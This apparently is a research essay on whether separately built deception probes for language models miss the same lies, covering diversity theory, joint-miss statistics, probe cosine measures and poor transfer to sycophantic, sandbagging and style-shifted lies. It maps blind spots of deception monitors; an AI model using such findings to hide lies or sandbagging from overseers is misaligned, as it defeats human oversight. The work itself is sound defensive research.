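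A second probe built with a very different method can also be a worse choice than a second probe built with the good method. Suppose method A's probes miss 10% of responses, and method B's miss 70%, hard and easy alike. B's misses are independent of A's, so an A probe and a B probe both miss 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of responses. Two separately built A probes both miss 6.8%. Yang's rules had a similar weakness in areas they did not target, where they missed 52.9% of the actions that needed blocking in an outside set.

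Popov and colleagues nonetheless find that requiring different methods is fairly safe when nobody knows which method is better. Suppose an operator wants at least one of two probes to meet some standard, and one method is ten times as likely as the other to produce a probe that falls short. Requiring one probe from each method gives better odds than letting the builders choose, unless each builder would pick the better method more than 76% of the time. This holds even if the two methods have exactly the same blind spots. If the operator already knows which method is better, using it for both probes gives the best odds of meeting the standard but gives up the hope of covering different cases.

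### When separating the builders is guaranteed to help

θ is usually impossible to estimate for a new project, so Salako and Strigini looked for conditions under which a change cannot increase the expected rate of joint failure, whatever θ is. Their results apply to systems that fail only when both parts fail. This describes two probes if a flag from either one raises the alarm.

Suppose two teams work in statistically identical ways and share a random input, such as a sample of training transcripts. Giving each team its own sample, drawn in the same way, never makes the expected result worse, because it leaves each team's difficulty function unchanged and removes only the extra variance from sharing. This guarantee holds only if nothing else changes. If the teams instead split one dataset in half, each has less to train on, so both probes may be worse and the guarantee no longer applies.

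If the teams use different methods, the shared factor must also affect them in compatible ways. The covariance it creates between their difficulty functions must be zero or positive on every case, regardless of the other factors they share. Salako and Strigini give the example of a client who changes the deadline. More time should make every input easier for both teams, so a deadline that varies for both at once creates positive covariance. Separate deadlines would be better if everything else stayed the same.

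When the covariance is negative, separating the teams makes joint failures more likely. A manager might use this by letting each team choose its own algorithm but forbidding them to choose the same one. That takes some coordination, so total isolation is not always best.

There is also a guarantee for mixing methods. If two probes from method A would have the same expected joint miss rate as two from method B, then one of each will do at least as well. Littlewood and Miller proved this for separate teams, and Salako and Strigini extended it to teams with shared influences. For separate teams the proof is short. The square (θA − θB)² can't be negative, and expanding it and averaging gives

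E[θA θB] ≤ ½ (E[θA²] + E[θB²])

So a mixed pair is never worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs, and if those are equally good, it is never worse than either. The second guarantee doesn't cover the probe that misses 70% of everything, because two such probes would both miss 49% of responses, while two A probes would both miss 6.8%.

Littlewood and Miller have a similar result for larger sets. With five probes and three equally good methods, dividing the probes two, two and one among the methods is better than dividing them three, one and one. They found no equally simple rule for majority voting among three programs. None of these results shows how large the benefit is, and in some cases it could be zero.

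### From programs to probes

The mathematics isn't specific to programs. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* applies it to methods of finding software faults, which are detectors of a sort. Several assumptions need checking for probes.

The model needs a population of probes that might have been built, with a probability for each. It could include every probe a competent team might produce, or only those that follow Apollo's recipe with different statements. The narrower the population, the closer θ is likely to be to 0 or 1 on each response, and the more two draws will overlap. Anyone who calls two probes "independent draws" should therefore specify the population they are drawn from.

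Littlewood and colleagues thought that θ could hardly ever be estimated for software, because this would take a large number of separately written programs. It is easier to estimate for probes, because researchers can train them by the thousand, as Natarajan and colleagues did, and could then count what share of them miss each response. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) uses a similar measure for other trained models, the proportion of a pool that fails to produce the reference label. But a thousand probes trained by one team show which responses are hard for that team's methods, and different responses might be hard for another team's.

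In the model, the distribution of cases is also fixed. If hard responses in the worked example rose from 10% to 30%, each probe would miss 26% and both would miss 20%, with no change to either probe. Someone who could produce only hard responses would get past both probes 67% of the time. A joint miss rate measured on ordinary cases can therefore be too low for a person or model that can seek out hard ones.

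Finally, builders have to agree on what counts as a miss. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that safety software can be judged against a specified function, while classifiers depend on reference labels that may be noisy. Builders who define deception differently can't share a single θ on the responses they label differently. Wrong labels also create apparent hard cases. If 1% of the responses labelled deceptive are actually honest, and every probe correctly leaves them unflagged, they will count as joint misses and add one percentage point to the joint miss rate. That is as much as independence predicts in total for two probes that each miss 10%.

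Even if all these assumptions hold, θ describes a population, and the two probes an operator runs can differ greatly from it. Popov and colleagues reanalyzed Knight and Leveson's data for the 162 pairs made of one program from each university. On average, these pairs failed together about 30 times as often as independence predicts, but only 36 of them had any joint failures. In another 72 pairs, at least one program never failed, and in the remaining 54, both programs failed but never on the same input. Some programs in those 54 pairs failed so rarely that even a million tests can't establish whether the pair fails together more or less often than independence predicts.

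## How to measure whether two detectors fail together

Suppose an operator runs two probes, A and B, on the same 1,000 deceptive responses. Each probe misses 100 responses, including 40 that both miss.

| | B catches it | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches it | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| A misses it | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the probes failed independently, about 10 responses would get past both (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1), so 40 is four times the expected number. Researchers usually reduce a table like this to a single statistic, but they have proposed many, and these can give opposite impressions of the same pair of probes.

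This table covers only deceptive responses, where a shared miss lets deception through. Honest responses need their own table because shared errors there reduce the reviewer's work, since two false alarms on the same response leave only one response to check. A measure computed over all responses would mix these two effects.

### Five measures from one table

The number of responses both probes catch is *a* (840), the number only B misses is *b* (60), the number only A misses is *c* (60), the number both miss is *d* (40), and the total is *n*.

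- Double-fault rate: d/n = 4%
- B's miss rate where A missed: d/(c + d) = 40%
- Disagreement: (b + c)/n = 12%
- Error correlation: φ = (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = 0.33
- Yule's Q: (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) = 0.81

φ is the ordinary Pearson correlation, with each miss written as 1 and each catch as 0. Both φ and Q are zero under independence and negative when the probes tend to miss different cases. To see what each measure hides, compare this pair of probes with three others.

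| | Original pair | Weak but independent | Rare misses | Nested misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| B misses | 10% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Both miss (double fault) | 4% | 4% | 0.1% | 2% |
| B's miss rate where A missed | 40% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Disagreement | 12% | 32% | 1.8% | 18% |
| φ | 0.33 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Q | 0.81 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |

The double-fault rate is the share of deception that both probes miss, so it is the figure an operator most needs when either probe can raise the alarm. But it doesn't show whether the probes tend to miss the same cases. It is 4% for the original pair, whose misses overlap heavily, and also 4% for two weaker probes that fail independently.

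Disagreement is harder to interpret, because probes can disagree equally often whether they fail together or separately. Two probes that each miss 6% of responses, with no overlap, disagree on 12% of responses. Two probes that each miss half of all responses also disagree on 12% if they share 88% of their misses.

Q exaggerates dependence when misses are rare. In the pair with rare misses, B catches nine out of ten responses that A missed, yet Q is higher than for the original pair.

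φ has trouble with unequal miss rates. In the nested pair, B misses everything A misses and is useless as a backup for A, but φ is only 0.29, the highest value those two miss rates allow. The failures of Knight and Leveson's programs 8 and 20 were nested in the same way, and their φ was only 0.59. The conditional miss rate does reveal the problem, provided one reads it in the right direction. B misses 100% of what A missed, but A misses only 10% of what B missed, so A is an excellent backup for B.

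φ also means different things at different miss rates. If both probes miss a share *m* of responses, then

P(B misses, given that A missed) = m + φ(1 − m)

If φ is 0.33 and both detectors have miss rate m, each detector misses 40% of the cases the other misses when m is 10%, and 34% when m is 1%. These shares are similar, but the first is four times what independence predicts and the second is 34 times. Anyone reporting φ should therefore also report both miss rates, though it is easier to publish the four counts they are calculated from.

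### Correcting for chance agreement

Raw agreement between two probes rises with their accuracy, even when their errors are independent. The original pair agree on 88% of deceptive responses, but two independent probes with the same miss rates would agree on 82%, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If each missed only 1%, independent probes would agree on 98%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to correct for this. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, to the right-or-wrong records:

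κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

For the original pair, this measure is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33, the same as φ. The two are always equal when the miss rates are equal. In a comparison of people with sixteen image classifiers using this measure, all the classifiers were trained on the same image collection, and their errors were more consistent with each other than people's errors were, regardless of architecture. Consistency between classifiers and people was close to chance in two of the three experiments that used altered images.

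Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as a copying rate. If B copies A's result on some fraction of cases and otherwise succeeds or fails independently, at the same rate as A, then κ equals that fraction. In the original pair, B behaves as if it copied A a third of the time. This interpretation does not hold when the miss rates differ. Different miss rates also limit how high κ can go, and κ is only 0.15 for the nested pair. If one probe makes no errors on the test, κ is zero however badly the other performs.

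*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which changes error consistency in two ways. CAPA counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to each answer instead of only the top choice. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the models would pick the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement uses the average probability each model gives to the right answer.

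CAPA's treatment of wrong answers makes no difference for probes, because each case has only one possible wrong answer. If the probes output yes or no, CAPA is the same as error consistency. If they output probabilities, CAPA can badly understate redundancy. For example, a probe might give the right label a probability of 0.9 on nine cases in ten and 0.1 on the tenth. Compared with an exact copy of itself, its observed agreement is 0.82 and its chance agreement is about 0.70, so CAPA is only 0.39, even though the copy would never catch anything the original missed. For alarms, it is safer to apply the thresholds first and then compare the decisions.

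Correcting for chance agreement does not remove every link between accuracy and similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with similarly accurate models from other developers, and the more accurate ones still made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern by looking only at questions both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. That method doesn't work for probes, because two probes that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer.

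None of these corrections accounts for difficulty. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) estimates how hard each task is from the failures of the other models in the pool, and counts only the joint failures beyond what that difficulty predicts. In the earlier example with easy and hard responses, two probes both missed 6.8% of the deception. Their φ is 0.64, but their excess joint failure after adjusting for difficulty is zero. The adjusted figure is useful to a builder who wants to know whether the probes fail together for reasons other than difficulty. An operator should use the unadjusted figure, because both probes miss that 6.8% whatever the cause.

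### Diversity measures as predictors

Engineers would like to use measures like these to choose which classifiers to combine, but the best-known test of that idea had discouraging results. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten measures, including φ, Q, disagreement and double fault. It also included the variance across cases in the share of classifiers that are correct, which is a sample version of Eckhardt and Lee's variance of difficulty.

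They first tested artificial teams whose members were equally accurate and whose pairs were all about equally dependent. Every measure predicted how much majority voting would improve on the best member, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 in absolute value. They then listed all 563 possible patterns of results for three classifiers that each get 18 of 30 cases right, which allowed some pairs in a team to be much more alike than others. The correlations fell to about 0.5 for most measures. In one of these teams, the average φ was slightly negative, which should favor majority voting, but the majority was right on only 17 cases, one fewer than each member alone.

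The measures did even worse on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to label breast masses as benign or malignant, giving each classifier a different subset of ten measurements. No measure's correlation with the gain from voting exceeded 0.38. Double fault's correlation even had the wrong sign, as teams with more shared error gained slightly more from voting. They still thought it right to aim for diverse classifiers, but doubted that anyone knew how to measure diversity usefully. In a similar study, Shipp and Kuncheva reported one positive finding, that double fault and the difficulty measure correlated reasonably well with the results of majority voting.

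*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) helps explain the weak results. Kim formed 31,900 groups of two to four language models from a pool of 30. In every group, some member was right on questions that the best member got wrong, yet majority voting beat the best member in only about 10% of groups of three. Before any adjustment, groups that disagreed more gained less from voting, largely because weaker models disagree more. The diversity measures were therefore mostly measuring accuracy. After Kim held accuracy fixed, only double fault had a consistently negative correlation with the gain. That correlation was modest (−0.43 for groups of three) and weaker on hard questions.

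Part of this overlap between the measures is arithmetic. For any pair,

average miss rate = double fault + ½ × disagreement

or 10% = 4% + 6% in the original pair. Once the miss rates are known, disagreement and double fault contain the same information.

These results are less discouraging for a pair of probes than they might seem. Both studies tested whether a diversity measure can predict how well a vote will perform. When a flag from either probe raises the alarm, the double-fault rate is the combined miss rate, so it directly measures misses on the cases tested and doesn't have to predict them. The rate may differ on new cases.

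### More than two probes

Pairwise measures don't determine how often three probes all miss the same response. If a probe C joins the original pair, also missing 100 responses and sharing 40 misses with each of the others, every pair has a φ of 0.33. All three probes miss 4% of the deceptive responses if the same 40 responses account for every overlap, but none if the overlaps have no responses in common.

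Some researchers convert the average correlation into an effective number of independent detectors:

effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

where *k* is the actual number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average φ of 0.391 among nine language models acting as judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average of 0.206 were worth 3.5. The formula describes how much averaging the judges reduces random error. It says little about shared blind spots. All nine judges in the first study were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independence predicts that this would happen on fewer than one item in the whole test. For an alarm, it is better to count directly how many cases all the detectors miss.

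### Comparing the directions of linear probes

With linear probes there is another approach, which is to compare their weights. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A · w_B/(|w_A| |w_B|)

The cosine between two probes' weight vectors can be very misleading, because it gives every dimension equal importance regardless of how much the activations vary along it. Suppose the activations have only two numbers, uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The weight vectors w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) have a cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposed. But nearly all the variation in their scores comes from the first number, which they weight identically, and the scores have a correlation of +0.83. The cosine can also make probes look more alike than they are. On the same activations, the weight vectors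 (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1) have a cosine of 0.92, but their scores have a correlation of −0.6.

Real activations are at least as uneven. Ying and colleagues found that their data on truthfulness had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes can differ in thousands of directions along which the activations barely vary and still give nearly the same scores.

The remedy is to weight the cosine by the covariance of the activations. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, define it as

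cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B/√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. This is exactly the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores. To see why, write the scores as s_A = w_A · h + b_A and s_B = w_B · h + b_B. The constants don't affect variances or covariances, so

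Cov(s_A, s_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B

Var(s_A) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_A

Var(s_B) = w_Bᵀ Σ w_B

Pearson's correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which gives the formula above. Ordinary cosine is the special case where all the numbers vary equally and independently.

The result also holds for probes that average over tokens, provided Σ is computed from the averaged activations, because the average of linear scores is the score of the average activation. It doesn't apply to probes that take the highest-scoring token, or to probes on different layers, whose weights apply to different activation vectors. In both cases, one can compute the correlation directly from the scores.

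### Shared skill and shared error

The covariance-weighted cosine, with Σ computed over positive and negative cases together, predicts well how a probe will transfer to another dataset. But that Σ is wrong for studying misses, because two good deception probes both score deceptive responses high and honest ones low. Their scores will therefore be strongly correlated over all cases even if their errors are unrelated.

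Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte use a standard result that separates the two effects. When half the cases are positive,

Σ_all = Σ_within + ¼ δδᵀ

where Σ_within is the average of the covariances inside each class, and δ is the difference between the average positive activation and the average negative one. The second term reflects the probes' shared ability to tell the classes apart.

Suppose each probe misses 10% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the class averages are about 3.6 standard deviations apart. Let the probes' scores be completely uncorrelated within each class, so that they fail independently. Their correlation over all cases is still

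(¼ × 3.6²)/(1 + ¼ × 3.6²) ≈ 0.76

So a high cosine computed this way is not evidence that the two detectors miss the same cases. Σ should be computed from only the positive cases when measuring shared misses, and from only the negative cases when measuring shared false alarms.

### From score correlation to joint misses

The table below converts the correlation between two probes' scores into a joint miss rate, the share of deceptive responses that both miss. It assumes that each probe misses 10% of deceptive responses and that their scores on those responses are jointly normal (the two-variable version of the bell curve).

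| Correlation of scores on deceptive responses | Both miss | B's miss rate where A missed | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 32% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.9% | 69% | 0.65 |

φ is lower than the score correlation because a threshold discards most of the information in a score. The original pair, with φ at 0.33, would have a score correlation of about 0.61. φ also changes with the threshold. If both probes lower their thresholds until each misses only 1%, a score correlation of 0.5 gives a φ of 0.12 instead of 0.25. Nothing about the probes' directions has changed.

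The normal assumption can be too optimistic, because it implies that overlap fades as misses become rarer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested formulas for predicting joint failure on 67 language models answering mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A formula calibrated to how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.6%, even though it allows for more overlap at the extremes than the normal one. On a harder set of problems, a formula based on the normal distribution predicted about an eighth as many failures shared by every model as actually occurred. The paper attributes the gap to a cluster of problems that every model fails, which no smooth curve fitted to pairs will capture.

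Probes could all miss a similar cluster of deceptive responses. Score correlation therefore can't replace counting the joint misses, though it is useful for screening because it uses every case and not just the few misses. Anyone who finds such a cluster should check the labels first.

### How many deceptive cases a test needs

Joint misses are rare with good probes, so a small test gives only a rough estimate of their rate. In a test of 100 deceptive responses with 4 joint misses, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 1% to 10%. This barely excludes 1%, the rate expected if the probes each miss 10% of deceptive responses and fail independently. With 40 joint misses in 1,000 responses, the interval is about 2.9% to 5.4%.

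Finding no joint misses at all doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

So if a test finds no joint misses in 300 deceptive responses, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the joint miss rate is below about 1%. The expected rate is 0.1% if three probes that each miss 10% fail independently. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes about 3,000 deceptive responses with no joint misses, or about 4,700 with one. To pass reliably, a set of probes would need a true rate well below 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.05%, it would have no joint misses in 3,000 responses only 22% of the time.

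Existing datasets are small by this standard. The versions of Apollo's roleplaying, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used contain 371, about 1,500 and about 1,000 examples respectively. They total just under 3,000 examples, some of which are honest.

Correlation measures need large samples as well. Klein and colleagues found that the confidence interval for error consistency (κ) was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and wider when the classifiers were nearly always right. When very accurate classifiers were tested on small samples, κ also tended to be too low, because it is zero if one classifier makes no errors in the sample. Two good probes tested on a few hundred cases may therefore look more independent than they are.

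The 3/n rule assumes that the cases are independent. A probe produces 200 scores on a 200-token response, but the response counts as one case. A hundred rewordings of one insider-trading scenario may provide little more evidence than a single version, because probes that catch the first will probably catch the rest.

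## What transfer between datasets shows about joint failure

Papers on deception probes rarely list the individual responses that each probe missed. They more often report transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another. Transfer is often poor, but this doesn't prove that the probes fail separately, though it can seem to. If a probe trained on roleplaying can't detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and a probe trained on sandbagging can't detect lies in roleplaying, they seem to have learned different things, so one might be expected to catch what the other misses.

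Whether it does depends on which lies the probes encounter. Suppose probes A and B each miss 5% of the kind of lie in their own training data and 98% of every other kind. Even if nobody recorded which lies they missed, the miss rates m_A and m_B on any one kind limit how often both can miss:

max(0, m_A + m_B − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(m_A, m_B)

Joint misses reach their upper limit if one probe misses everything the other misses, and their lower limit if the two probes' misses overlap as little as possible.

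| Kind of lie | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A's training data | 5% | 98% | 3–5% |
| In B's training data | 98% | 5% | 3–5% |
| In neither | 98% | 98% | 96–98% |

If half of all lies are A's kind and half are B's, each probe misses 51.5% of them, but only 3 to 5% get past both, far below the 26.5% expected if their misses were independent. Here the probes cover each other's gaps, but only one probe works on each kind of lie. Adding B reduces the misses on A's kind by at most two percentage points, so the pair has hardly any redundancy.

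Both probes miss almost all lies of a kind that appears in neither dataset. Poor transfer between A's data and B's does not indicate this shared failure.

A probe that transfers badly may also rank cases backwards, scoring honest responses as more deceptive than lies. If such a probe has an AUROC of 0.2 on some dataset, and its scores are normally distributed with the same spread for lies and honest responses, it catches about 0.02% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. Flagging a response when either this probe or a good one does so adds false alarms but catches almost no additional lies. Averaging the two probes' scores is worse because it misses lies that the good probe would catch alone. At the same 1% false alarm rate, a good probe that misses 10% of lies would miss about 41% after averaging with an unrelated probe that ranks at chance, and about 73% after averaging with the reversed one.

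Researchers usually present transfer results as a matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. Each row shows how well one probe generalizes. The columns matter more for joint failure, because low values throughout a column mean that every probe in the matrix is bad at detecting the kind of lie in that test dataset.

### Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies

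Ying and colleagues found two such columns. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five kinds of statement: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (facts about Frodo or Peter Pan) and ethical. Each kind had about 1,200 statements, half of them true, except for the ethical set, which had 4,000. Every probe was a logistic regression on the average activation at layer 33.

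Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the other kinds. For example, the probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. Some probes also worked on Apollo's more realistic datasets.

The researchers then built a dataset of sycophantic lies. They asked the model multiple-choice science questions without context and treated its answers as its beliefs. Then they asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who states an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its own answer to the user's. They paired each lie with an honest response to the same question and biography, where the user instead states the model's original answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time.

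In the expectation-inverted dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true reply counts as the lie.

Probes trained on the five kinds of statement almost entirely failed on both datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. If the scores are normally distributed, a probe at that level catches 1.6% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Two such probes would both miss at least 96.8% of the lies, however their errors are related.

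Probes built with earlier methods did no better on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues tried the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark's difference of means, and an unsupervised method. These probes differ in training text, fitting procedure and choice of tokens about as much as probes from separate teams might.

Some of this failure may depend on what counts as a lie. In the expectation-inverted set the lies are true statements, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC near 0. The probes scored close to 0.5, which suggests that the request for dishonesty disrupts them and doesn't just change which answer counts as correct. A probe trained on sycophancy cases classifies new ones well, so the activations must differ somehow between lies and honest responses. But the user disagrees with the model's original answer in every lie and agrees with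 it in every paired honest response, so the probe could be detecting the disagreement instead of the lie.

Training one probe on all the datasets together restored detection. That probe did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe, so a single direction can handle every kind of lie in the study. But its training data included sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, so its success doesn't show that broad training will catch kinds of lies missing from the training data. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

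Part of the sycophancy gap seems to come from the monitored model. Llama-70B exists as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as a chat model with further training. Probes trained on four of the kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model but 0.62 in the chat model. In the 8B version the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. Anyone who probes the chat model gets the harder problem, whatever data they bring. (In two Qwen models, the same drop appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.)

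### Directions at right angles

Other researchers have concluded that truth has no common direction. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's answers were correct. Probes transferred among three datasets of general factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or mathematics datasets. The cosine between two probes' weights was usually below 0.5. When the researchers limited the probes to a few dimensions, most pairs shared less than 15% of them. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a similar pattern across five models and three tasks, with no cosine above 0.31.

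An incorrect answer is not a lie if the model believes it, so these results bear on deception only indirectly. A more general difficulty is that two builders could produce nearly perpendicular probes that are both good at detecting the same lies. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between probes was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with excellent transfer. They also trained a series of probes on all their datasets, removing each probe's direction from the activations before training the next. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each classified well across the datasets.

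Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the activations predicts transfer much better than the ordinary cosine does. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In the Apple study, the ordinary cosine explained 35%.

The 98% is less informative about joint failure than it sounds. Each cosine compares a transferred probe with the probe trained on the test dataset itself. That local probe is nearly perfect, so its scores almost match the labels, and any probe that correlates strongly with it will classify well too. Now suppose that probes A and C, trained on other datasets, each have a weighted cosine of 0.8 with the local probe. The cosine between A and C can be anything from

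0.8 × 0.8 − √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.28

up to 1. A and C would have about the same transfer score at either extreme, although they'd be far better backups for each other at 0.28 than at 1.

The two studies' results on training with several datasets at once both fit the view that one probe can cover many kinds of case, provided that its builder has examples of each. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance fell substantially on every task. A more elaborate detector, with sixteen small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better. When they included all seven tasks in training, their probe performed nearly as well as the specialised ones. Ying and colleagues' joint probe was also trained on every kind of case in its test, so its results don't contradict the drop on held-out tasks.

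*How well do truth probes generalise?*, an earlier study from 2024, reported more encouraging results on transfer to unseen data. It compared about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, combining eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. In the middle and later layers, 36% of probes kept more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. The 80% threshold is fairly low. If the best probe is 95% accurate, another probe passes with an accuracy just over 76%, and guessing between two equally common answers would keep 53% of the best probe's accuracy.

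### Reversed rankings in small models

In August 2026, an independent researcher trained separate probes on Apollo's roleplaying, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets, using five open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and tested each probe on the other two datasets. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, and 0.468 over the 30 tests on a different dataset.

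Probes trained on roleplaying did consistently worse than chance on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 across all five models, even though the overall average was close to 0.5. The other 25 tests average about 0.52. Reversing the sign of the roleplaying probes' scores would have given AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84 on sandbagging, but an operator would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong.

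These results have several limits:

- The models were small, and the experiment did not include the 70B model for which Apollo built its probe.
- The 70B model had written all the responses. The small models only processed the text, so they may not have represented it as a lie of their own.
- Two of the datasets are small. Roleplaying has only 84 honest examples, and insider trading has 171 examples in total.
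- Roleplaying consists of free-form dialogue and sandbagging of multiple-choice answers. Sandbagging probes scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on their own dataset even in the 1B model, which suggests an easy shortcut. In a follow-up, simply knowing which of two question collections an item came from predicted the sandbagging label with an AUROC of 0.946.

The reversal also depends on the probe's design. In the follow-up, on a 3B Llama model, a probe trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.221 with activations averaged over the whole response and 0.577 with only the last four tokens. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports 0.606 on the same 8B Llama model that had given 0.157. It used a probe at layer 15 of 32, while the August experiment used a layer about a quarter of the way through, and the two experiments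 also scaled the activations differently.

Probes with AUROCs of 0.157 and 0.606 fail almost equally at a strict threshold. If false alarms are held to 1% and scores are normally distributed, both would miss more than 97% of sandbagging. The reversed probe (0.157) would catch about one lie in 11,000, and the other would catch 2.6%.

Reversals also occur beyond this experiment and Ying and colleagues' probe trained on expectation-inverted lies. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested five linear probes on a varied collection of deception datasets after entering a lie-detection competition in July 2026. Every probe did very well on some datasets and had a statistically significant reversal on at least one other. The group's final entry used only one linear probe, and only when the transcript included tool use and a text-based check had found no factual claims to verify.

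The competition also had three baseline probes, so its results form another matrix to check for low columns. On Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, the baseline probes had AUROCs between 0.475 and 0.491 on one validation dataset and between 0.507 and 0.548 on the other. EleutherAI's combined method reached 0.987 and 0.905 on the same data. The lies were therefore detectable, even though all three baseline probes scored close to chance.

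Deception probes may transfer especially badly between datasets. Kirch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, tested probes for eight model behaviours, and AUROC fell the most for deception when the type of data changed.

### Different cues, same misses

Detectors transfer badly partly because they learn the surface features of their training data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples of models lying and telling the truth in 12 settings, then fine-tuned Gemma models to answer whether they had lied. These detectors learn from labelled lies in much the same way as activation probes, though they are not probes themselves.

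Training on half the types of lie raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any training. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC in that range means catching 6 to 9% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. Detectors transferred better between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability also worked on chess sandbagging, where the model pretends to be a weaker player. Detectors trained on factual lies failed on roleplay, and detectors trained on other types of lie could barely detect sandbagging.

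Lie detectors that transfer poorly between datasets can still fail together. Detectors that learn surface cues will learn different ones from different datasets, which makes separate failure seem plausible. But a new kind of lie may contain none of those cues, and both detectors would then miss it for different reasons. Similarly, unrelated programming mistakes made Knight and Leveson's programs fail on the same inputs.

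Style is one cue that probes can rely on. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data raised it to about 0.98, even on styles the probes had not seen. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) controls for another cue with a test set in which honest and lying models both deny knowing the answer, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising a denial.

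That test set comes from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues. It includes lies that a prompt asks for and lies that developers trained into a model. Cooney and colleagues report that two quite different kinds of detector performed near chance in many of its settings: probes of Apollo's type, and classifiers that use the probabilities a model gives to yes-or-no answers on unrelated questions.

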